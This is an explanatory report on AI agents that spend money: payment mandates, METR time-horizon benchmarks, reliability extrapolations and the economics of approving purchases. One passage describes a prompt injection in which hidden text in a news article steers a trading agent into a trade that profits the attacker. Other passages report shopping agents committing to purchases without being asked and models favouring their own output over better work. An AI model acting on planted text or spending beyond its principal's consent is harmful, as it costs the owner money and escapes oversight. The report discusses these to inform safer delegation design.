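# AI agents as economic actors: longer tasks and autonomous financial decisions

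## What counts as an agent making its own financial decision

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a program that it writes and runs, or a payment service. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. AI developers and payment companies are now building ways for agents to pay. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet for agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Agents have also become able to complete much longer tasks. It is an open question whether people who delegate longer tasks also delegate the financial decisions within them. One might expect so, since organising an event or stocking a shop requires buying things. Answering the question requires a fairly exact definition of a financial decision by an agent.

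The field has no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, acknowledges this and defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Tools also matter for financial decisions, because a model without them can only discuss a purchase.

### What an agent needs in order to pay

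The model only produces text. Software around it supplies a goal and a list of tools. When the model writes a request to use a tool, say to open a supplier's price list, the software carries out the request and returns the result as more text. The model then chooses its next step based on that result. The loop runs until the model outputs a completion message or a question, or until a person interrupts it.

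This design is vulnerable because instructions reach the model as text, and so do web pages, e-mails and invoices written by strangers. In a prompt injection, someone plants text where an agent will read it, to make the agent act against its principal's wishes. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, gives the example of a news article with hidden text that instructs a trading agent to make a particular trade. The attacker profits from the trade, and the payment may be impossible to reverse.

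For example, the owner of a six-person firm that makes garden tools might tell an agent to arrange a stand at a spring trade fair for $8,000. This takes six payments: $3,600 to the organiser for floor space, and the rest to other suppliers for display wall and furniture rental ($1,900), printed banners ($700), freight ($600), two hotel rooms ($960) and an app that scans visitors' badges ($40 a month). That leaves $200.

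An agent needs a credential, funds and permission for each payment. A credential is whatever the payment system accepts as proof that the payer may use an account, such as a card number, a cryptographic key or a payment token (a substitute card number that the issuer can restrict to one agent, merchant or amount). Funds are the money or credit used to make the payment. Permission is the principal's consent to this purchase or to purchases of this kind. An agent that finds the company card saved in a browser has a credential and funds but may not have permission.

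*Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a system for checking who may authorise what, gives an example that distinguishes the three. A manager lets an agent handle invoices from approved vendors within dollar limits, but doesn't give it unrestricted access to the company's bank account. A routine invoice for $3,800 is within the agent's authority. Later, two $4,000 payments come up at the same time, when only $5,000 of the agent's monthly allowance is left. The system reserves money for one and rejects the other, even if the bank account holds enough for both.

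An agent may have technical permission to make a purchase and still be wrong to make it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a benchmark of shopping agents, keeps the agent's credential the same across cases and measures whether buying without asking was appropriate. A customer may want to think about a purchase first, even when the product suits them perfectly.

### A ladder of financial authority

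A financial decision is a choice that commits money: whether to buy or sell, what to buy or sell, with whom, and at what price. A principal can hand over some of these choices and keep the rest. In the trade-fair stand example, the agent's role depends on which choices it has been given.

| Authority | What the agent does | What the owner still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Compares hall positions and suppliers, and recommends some | Everything that commits money |
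| Preparing a purchase | Fills in the booking form and a furniture basket, and stops before checkout | Whether to buy, and what to change first |
| Paying with per-purchase approval | Takes each of the six orders to the point of payment and pays once the owner confirms | Yes or no to each order |
| Paying under a mandate | Picks a furniture supplier and pays, within a limit of $1,900 and a delivery date | The purpose and limits of each kind of purchase |
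| Dividing a budget among aims | Splits the $8,000 between position, display, travel and the rest | The goal and the total |
| Acting on its own account | Books a stand, or decides against one, with money it controls itself | Nothing, because the agent spends for no owner |

An AI that only gives financial advice is clearly not making its own financial decisions. ChatGPT's personal-finance feature, for example, can view a user's balances, transactions and debts but cannot execute a transaction, according to Gulf News' *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT*.

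Even preparing a purchase can involve making part of the decision, since the owner sees only one full cart out of the hundreds that were possible. *Preference Is Not Permission* ranks an agent's actions from recommending through shortlisting, filling a cart and checking out to purchasing, and counts everything from filling a cart upwards as a commitment. The choice of threshold hardly matters for most models, but in cases where the grounds for buying unasked were weak, Llama-4-Maverick committed 77% of the time if a full cart counts and 10% if only checkout and purchase do. A claim that agents "buy without permission" can therefore depend almost entirely on which actions are counted as buying.

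Under per-purchase approval, the principal confirms every payment before the agent makes it. ChatGPT Wallet, which lets OpenAI's personal agents (called dots) make purchases, works this way. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

A mandate is an owner's advance instruction that lets an agent pay within stated limits without further approval. The most common limit is a spending cap per purchase, per period or per task. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical standard from Google, describes two modes. In "human present" mode, the user sees the finished order and approves it. In "human not present" mode, the user approves a set of constraints, and the agent later assembles an order that meets them and signs it. Visa and OpenAI plan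 a similar system in which consumers and businesses set their own spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval rules, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

Limits on an agent's payments can be fairly detailed. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol that runs eight checks before each payment, including the amount, the time of day, whether the payee is on an approved list, whether this is the first payment to that payee, and the remaining budget. A payment that fails a check goes to the owner's phone. The checks run in ordinary code outside the language model, so a planted instruction that misleads the model still cannot raise the limit. This holds only if the agent cannot sign payments without going through that code, an assumption Wang states.

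The owner's instruction, a stand for $8,000, gives the agent more discretion than a string of mandates would. The agent can take a corner position with a bare table or a cheaper one with a good display, and the right choice depends on what the stand is for. A firm looking for orders from passing buyers wants the corner, while one that has invited its existing distributors to a meeting may prefer to spend on furniture. An agent that splits the budget is therefore partly deciding what the owner is trying to achieve. The cap limits how much the owner can lose but barely limits this choice. Existing standards also fit this kind of instruction awkwardly. AP2 mandates can carry a cumulative budget, but *ActWithin* (2026), a paper on batches of delegated payments, points out that the list of permitted items in one advance authorisation does not by itself cover several checkouts.

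An own-account agent controls funds and spends them without anyone approving or directing each purchase, and it may pay its own running costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter version, a system that obtains and spends enough resources to keep itself running without a fixed human sponsor. In the trade-fair example, the agent itself, rather than a firm, would sell garden tools online, pay for its computing from its revenue, and book a stand if it expected the extra orders to cover the cost.

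A wallet alone does not put an agent in this position. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that operators can still shut down the model or the servers, and argues that a wallet gives an agent automation but not independence from human control. If the garden-tool firm gave its agent a list of what to buy and a wallet with $8,000 in stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency, usually the dollar), the agent would still be paying under a mandate.

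One task can use several rungs at once. Delegation works best where preferences are explicit, results are easy to check and stakes are low, according to *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), a paper on recommender systems. Freight meets all three conditions. For example, the owner can easily check whether the crates arrived on Monday. The position in the hall meets none of them very well, so a sensible owner might leave the freight to the agent but insist on seeing the floor plan.

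### Standing orders, trading programs and chatbots

Software moved money by itself long before language models. A standing order pays the rent every month, and trading programs have placed orders by fixed rules for decades. Mao and colleagues separate the newer systems with a four-part definition. An autonomous financial agent runs on one or more language models and

1. keeps a persistent state that includes assets or a means of payment,
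2. plans and executes financial transactions independently,
3. works without human approval of each transaction, and
4. deals with outside systems such as payment networks, exchanges or other agents.

Mao and colleagues' definition excludes a chatbot that gives financial advice, because it cannot execute anything. It also excludes standing orders and trading programs that follow fixed rules, because they do not plan. Co-pilots, their term for tools that wait for a person to confirm each trade, do not qualify because they need that approval. The mandate is therefore the lowest rung of the ladder that meets the definition, and ChatGPT Wallet, as OpenAI launched it, does not meet it.

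*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) instead draws the boundary at the capacity to start or materially shape a transaction under delegated authority. By that test, a simple script with access to a wallet may count, while a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot create obligations does not. The test suits Gong's subject, the infrastructure that financial markets need, because a bad payment does the same damage whether a script or a language model sent it. It is less suited to identifying who made the decision, because the person who wrote the script decided in advance what it would do in each case.

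Gong's phrase "materially shape" covers cases that the four-part definition leaves out, such as when an owner confirms the only basket on the screen. The owner has approved the purchase, but the agent chose the supplier. A purchase that the owner approves individually is best treated as a shared decision. The decision becomes the agent's own when no person confirms the payment and the instruction left the agent a real choice about what to buy, from whom, at what price or whether to buy at all.

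The badge-scanning app is a harder case. If the owner subscribes and the vendor charges the card $40 every month, the arrangement is effectively a standing order. The agent could instead make the payments itself, under a mandate to renew up to twelve times at no more than $40 each. AP2 allows this, since its mandates can limit how often a payment recurs. The agent then has a means of payment, needs no approval and deals with an outside system, but it plans nothing, and a ten-line script would pay the same sums. The agent does make a financial decision if the owner tells it to keep the app for as long as it is worth having, and it renews after counting the contacts the app brought in and comparing a rival's price.

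The bank statement shows $40 a month in all three cases, so an investigator cannot tell from payment records alone how often agents decide for themselves. The investigator would also need to see the instruction the agent was given and, preferably, records from a month in which the agent cancelled.

### Three things that people call autonomy

Writers use "autonomy" for three separate things: how hard a task an agent can complete, how long it runs unattended, and how much authority it has over money.

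The usual measure of how long a task an agent can complete is the task time horizon. This is the time human experts need for tasks at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%. The research organisation METR produces the best-known estimates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the figure measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long agents can act autonomously. Agents usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

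An agent's running time can be far shorter than its horizon. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours of human work for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic compared this with how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping. Around the start of 2026, even the 99.9th percentile was only about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR tests models with no human interaction, while real users interrupt. Running time can also exceed the horizon, as when an agent spends a month on the very easy task of checking hotel prices once an hour.

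Neither figure measures how much money an agent may spend. A mediocre agent may have $8,000 to spend while one that can plan the whole trade fair has no payment card. Researchers disagree about whether authority tends to rise with ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, describes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which higher levels of autonomy arrive as capability advances. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. It ranks agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and illustrates the levels with one agent whose model, tools and request stay the same. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Feng and colleagues are surely right that autonomy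 can be set separately from capability, but this doesn't show whether, in practice, people who have a more capable agent choose to keep approving its purchases.

### The claim in four links

The claim that longer tasks lead to autonomous financial decisions depends on a chain:

1. Agents become able to finish longer tasks.
2. Those tasks include spending money.
3. Principals move their approval from the purchase to the instruction.
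4. Banks, merchants and the law let the payments through.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent could get steadily better at them without buying anything, so progress on longer tasks does not necessarily lead to autonomous financial decisions. Marco Mahrus, OpenAI's head of partnerships and commerce, told Axios that agents will increasingly help people with "tasks that involve money". His statement is stronger evidence of what OpenAI intends to sell than of what people will use.

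The usual argument for the third link is that approval becomes a burden. Anthropic observes that step-by-step approval gets less practical as the number of steps grows, and Wang remarks that requiring a human to approve every call to a paid service defeats the purpose of delegating. But an agent might take several hundred steps to arrange the stand and make only six payments, and six fingerprint scans are not much of a burden for someone spending $8,000. The argument is much stronger for an agent that makes thousands of tiny purchases of data or computing. OpenAI does expect approval to loosen for shoppers as well. Steele reports that the company's goal is for agents to have more control eventually.

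Agents can also gain authority without becoming able to do longer tasks. Feng and colleagues note that a less capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks, so an owner might well let a weak agent book the cheapest freight. A rise in payments made without human approval would then show that people trust agents with small tasks, not that agents can handle longer ones.

The fourth link is outside the principal's control. OpenAI says that for ChatGPT Wallet to work, websites must avoid accidentally blocking agents, and risk systems must recognise agents' purchases as legitimate. Some retailers block agents deliberately, and Steele mentions bans by both retailers and service providers. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa plans to judge disputes by essentially its existing rules, which depend on whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly.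 Intent is simple to establish when the consumer approves each purchase, but less so under a mandate. The owner of the garden-tool firm, for example, intended to have a stand but may never have heard of the company that supplied the display wall.

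## Benchmarks of how long a task agents can complete

The best-known evidence that agents can finish longer tasks is METR's chart of task time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The chart covers mainly software tasks, and its headline figure is the 50% horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. A firm that lets an agent pay its suppliers needs a success rate much nearer 100%, and METR does not measure a horizon for success rates that high.

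### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks of widely varying length. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Making a program that tests trades on past data run 30 times faster takes eight hours. This last task involves trading but puts no money at risk.

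METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

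Each agent then attempts every task about eight times. A program scores the attempts, and METR converts each score into a pass or a fail, with the pass mark set at roughly human performance. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the task's length in human time. METR fits h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

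A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If purchases follow the same pattern, an owner could learn from a few trials which ones to leave to the agent. For example, the agent might always book freight correctly but always misread the floor plan. But the trials would be a poor guide once a supplier redesigned its website.

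METR also counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and paying 1,000 routine invoices is likewise a task of a few minutes done 1,000 times. An agent with a short horizon could therefore do the work of a firm's whole accounts-payable department, if it almost never made a mistake. Arranging the trade-fair stand can only partly be split into independent pieces. The hotel booking hardly depends on the banners, but the furniture depends on the floor space, and all six payments share one budget.

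### The trend and its error bars

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The pace depends partly on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of real problems in open-source software, they found a doubling time of about 70 days.

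In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new suite, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. The old suite gave 165 days for the same period, so some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change of tasks, as METR acknowledges.

The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. In the table, the figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the others come from *Time Horizon 1.1*.

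| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model passes nearly every task in the suite, leaving few hard enough to show where it starts to fail. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. A few tasks can change the result substantially. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research-engineering tasks. No task in the suite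 is longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

The human times are a further source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR, however, estimates that correcting for noise in task lengths might lower the longest 50% horizons by around 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. The growth in horizons is therefore much better established than the claim that any particular agent can do a 12-hour task.

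The growth has also outpaced informed forecasts. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a top horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

Later models have been too strong for the old suite. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. It judged the result consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but still saw the model misread nuanced instructions. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee, and added a few tests of its own. By November, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a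 program can verify. These expert judgements rely partly on the developer's own evidence and are harder for outsiders to check than a fitted curve.

METR has since built harder tests, with tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where a task needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

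### What the tasks leave out

Purchases are probably harder for agents than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues say their suite may not represent real work because, among other reasons, a program can score every task, agents don't have to deal with other agents, and resources are rarely limited. When an agent buys the garden-tool firm's stand, no program can score how well the stand suits the firm, suppliers respond and change their prices, and the agent can spend only $8,000.

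To test how much such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources are limited, whether the surroundings change during the task and whether a mistake is irreversible. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that progress is not confined to tidy tasks, and that agents become able to complete messy tasks later than tidy ones of the same length.

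Agents also lack background knowledge that an employee would have. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it, and that agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. A task that takes a newcomer an hour might therefore take an insider three to twelve minutes. An owner who has been to the same trade fair for ten years knows which corner of the hall is draughty and which furniture supplier delivers late. The booking is a longer task for an agent that hasn't been told these things.

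Automatic scoring also overstates agents' abilities. METR found that performance drops substantially when people grade the work as a whole. In one METR study, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed automated tests, because the changes broke unrelated code, ignored the project's conventions or did not really fix the problem. A shopping agent could similarly order furniture that meets the budget and deadline but doesn't fit through the hall's doors.

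METR analysed nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, self-driving and computer use, and found rates of improvement broadly similar to the original seven-month doubling in software. The time horizons differed, however, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The similar growth rates make it plausible that agents are getting better at purchasing, but do not justify assuming that METR's 12-hour estimate for software also applies to purchasing.

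### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Payments need high reliability partly because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of payments. If the garden-tool firm's agent gets each of its six payments right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all six right only 26% of the time. With 99% reliability on each payment, it will get all six right 94% of the time.

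The kind of failure also matters. METR scores all failures alike, but an agent that abandons a booking wastes the owner's afternoon, while one that books the wrong week may lose the owner $3,600. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs by two older models. An early version of GPT-4 failed by repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 runs. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32 runs, and gave up too soon in half of the 32. Giving up is much safer when money is involved, because an agent that keeps retrying a payment that seems to have failed might pay three times.

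METR publishes no 99% horizon, but one can be calculated by extending its curve. For Opus 4.6, METR estimates horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%. Rounding the second figure to one hour gives a slope β of about 0.56. Setting p to 99% in the formula then gives a horizon of about 11 seconds.

A different curve gives a much longer one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. This would happen if a task were a chain of small steps, all of which the agent had to get right. Success would then decline like the amount of a radioactive substance, by half over each further stretch of length h:

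p = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Under this rule, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, so its 99% horizon would be about ten minutes.

| Task length in human time | Success on METR's curve | Success on Ord's curve |
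|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 99.1% | 99.98% |
| 15 minutes | 90% | 98.6% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 65% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |

The two curves are constructed to agree at 12 hours, and the gap between them matters most in practice on short tasks, which most purchases resemble. Booking two hotel rooms might take a person 15 minutes. If that were as hard for the agent as a software task of the same length, it would fail about one time in ten on METR's curve and one time in seventy on Ord's.

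Ord's rule fits the 2025 data about as well as METR's curve does, using one parameter per agent instead of two. It would also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at almost the same pace. If the rule holds, agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People may be better at it. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and their success rate at 12 hours was still above 20%, well above what the rule predicts. Ord cautions that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern, and he presents the whole argument as suggestive until it is formally tested with statistics.

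If Ord is right, raising the success rate at a given task length from 50% to 99% takes about six doublings of the horizon. That is roughly four years at the original seven-month pace, and a little over two at the 131-day pace.

The rule fits Opus 4.6 less well than it fitted older models. It predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's estimate is just over one. Part of the problem may be that METR's curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The better record lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now fall more steeply, but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. With those two figures, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes instead of 11 seconds, so a change in results on easy tasks can multiply the extrapolated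 figure by about twenty.

Results on short tasks test Ord's rule more directly. Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on 82 tasks that take a person up to four minutes, according to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of the suite. The rule predicts more than 99.6%. This is only weak evidence against the rule, because one faulty task would lower the average by 1.2 percentage points.

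The failure rate may also change during a task. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely, at least in models that do not reason at length before answering. When Qwen3 did reason at length, its accuracy stayed relatively stable up to the hundredth turn. Assuming a constant failure rate may therefore be a fair approximation for newer models but too optimistic for simpler ones.

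In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question the assumption in both curves that success falls steadily as tasks get longer. They re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. A horizon can therefore grow from 3 to 30 minutes far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Many online purchases probably take a person between 2 and 30 minutes. If their difficulty follows the same pattern as that of software tasks, an agent that can be trusted with a three-minute order can almost be trusted with a half-hour one, and the time an order takes a person is a poor guide to whether it needs checking.

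The 11-second and ten-minute figures are both extrapolations, made by choosing a curve and extending it well past the range where the data can correct it. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester would need to see it pass about 300 independent tasks without a failure, and METR's entire suite has 228. A payment company that could match agents' purchases with later refunds and complaints could measure reliability much better than any benchmark builder.

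Agents should also be compared with people. METR's analysis mentions research that estimates people fail at trivial tasks between 0.5% and 1% of the time. An owner who won't delegate to an agent until it is perfect holds it to a higher standard than a human office manager.

### Success rates on real work

AI developers have begun to report how their agents do on work that their staff need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success varied with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

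A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of at most a few hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, was already 12 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from such comparisons that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam puts the METR-based 80% horizon for the best models of September 2026 at 26.7 hours. This is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times the one inside Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

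Naam is right that real work gives much lower figures, but the size of the gap is doubtful. His source extrapolates the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and not from a METR measurement. METR also removes tasks with confusing instructions, while a researcher at OpenAI may hand an agent a vague request or, as critics have pointed out to Naam, an experiment that was never going to work. However, an owner's requests to a purchasing agent are likely to be closer to the researcher's than to METR's, since a request like "Get us a decent stand for $8,000" would fail METR's quality checks.

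The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard it applies to people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders of the first round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 reached 82% in the November round, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. None of the six models tested met Epoch's employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

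These scores show the share of marks earned against a list of requirements, so 82% is not the chance that a piece of work is good enough to use. Partial credit is particularly misleading for purchases. If an agent booked a stand at the right fair, with the right floor area, price and power supply but for the wrong dates, it might earn 80% of the marks even though the firm would have no stand when it needed one.

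According to Hong, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that bias could review a poor basket of furniture and approve it, so asking it to double-check before it pays is a weak substitute for showing the basket to the owner or having separate software enforce a limit.

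## Economic theory of when people stop approving each purchase

Asking the owner to approve every purchase takes up their time and can delay the work. As tasks get longer, owners have to decide whether the protection is still worth the time and delay. Economists studied much the same decision about employees and contractors long before AI agents existed, and some of their results apply to AI agents too.

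### Why longer tasks contain more purchases

Longer jobs tend to require more purchases, because they are more likely to need something the firm doesn't already have. For example, finding the date of a trade fair takes no purchases, arranging a stand takes six, and managing a year's programme of four fairs would take about two dozen. Long software tasks are an exception.

Agents may also increase the number of purchases in a given job. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, starts from Ronald Coase's insight that transaction costs, the costs of using a market, shape how people organise firms. These costs include learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. For people, they are largely working time, but an agent may do the same work at very low marginal cost. Some purchases that were too much trouble would then become worthwhile. The owner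 of the garden-tool firm wouldn't spend an afternoon looking for a coffee machine to rent for two days, but an agent could.

Some people will use an agent because it makes better choices than they do. Shahidi and colleagues expect others to accept choices that are no better, or somewhat worse, because delegating takes far less effort. People who delegate to save time are unlikely to spend it checking the agent's work.

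*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests that agents could also reduce the number of purchases. They may make it cheaper to coordinate work inside a firm, so firms could grow and do for themselves what they now buy. In one model the paper cites, falling coordination costs abruptly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms that span many industries. Whether a typical task comes to involve more or fewer purchases therefore depends on whether the cost of buying from others falls faster than the cost of coordinating work internally. An increase seems likelier for small firms and households, because they have less scope to do the work themselves. A six-person firm, for example, is unlikely to open its own print shop.

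Hadfield and Koh are mainly interested in agents that might, in the coming decade, carry out complex plans over long periods with little direct oversight. In an example they borrow from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, an owner tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The agent could hardly do this without buying stock and advertising, even though the owner didn't specify any purchases. If it spent the $100,000 in $50 orders, the owner would have to approve 2,000 of them.

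### When a check is worth its cost

A simple model covers the main considerations. Checking a purchase pays when

d × q × L > c + w

Here q is the chance that the purchase is bad, L is the loss if it is, and d is the share of bad purchases that a check catches. c is the cost of the owner's attention, and w is the cost of making the agent wait.

Suppose that 2% of an agent's purchases are bad, the owner catches 80% of those when checking, and each check costs $1 of the owner's time. If a bad purchase would lose $40, a check saves an average of 0.8 × 0.02 × $40 = $0.64, which is less than it costs. If a bad purchase would lose $1,000, a check saves $16 and is worth making. But if the request arrives in the evening and waiting until morning costs $20, perhaps because a discount expires at midnight, the check costs $21, which is more than it saves. The break-even loss is (c + w) / (d × q), the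 cost of checking and waiting divided by the chance that a check catches a bad purchase. It is $62.50 when the owner answers at once and $1,312.50 when the agent has to wait overnight.

The table applies these illustrative figures to the trade-fair stand, assuming that a bad purchase loses its whole price.

| Purchase | Possible loss | Average saving from a check | Worth checking at once ($1)? | Worth an overnight wait ($21)? |
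|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor space | $3,600 | $57.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Display wall and furniture | $1,900 | $30.40 | Yes | Yes |
| Hotel rooms | $960 | $15.36 | Yes | No |
| Banners | $700 | $11.20 | Yes | No |
| Freight | $600 | $9.60 | Yes | No |
| Badge-scanning app, one month | $40 | $0.64 | No | No |

The loss from a mistaken purchase can differ greatly from its price. A mistaken hotel booking with free cancellation costs almost nothing if someone notices in time, whereas a $600 freight order to the wrong city could waste everything else the firm has spent on the fair. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls for stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as financial trades. It also proposes a floor below which short, predictable and unimportant tasks skip the elaborate safeguards, because the overhead would exceed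 the value of the task.

Task length, which isn't a term in the formula, matters mainly through waiting and the number of interruptions. During a ten-minute task the owner is probably still at the desk, but an agent that works through the night may need to pay someone at 2 a.m. Waits also add up when one purchase depends on another. If each of the six payments waited a separate night for approval, the checks would cost $126 and save $124.80. If the owner could approve all six from one list in the morning, the checks would cost only $26. A single list may not work, though, because the agent can't sensibly choose furniture until it knows the floor space.

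An agent can lose less time waiting for an answer by doing other work in the meantime. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this case. In the same model, however, several agents compete for one person's attention, so an owner with ten agents may be slower to answer each of them.

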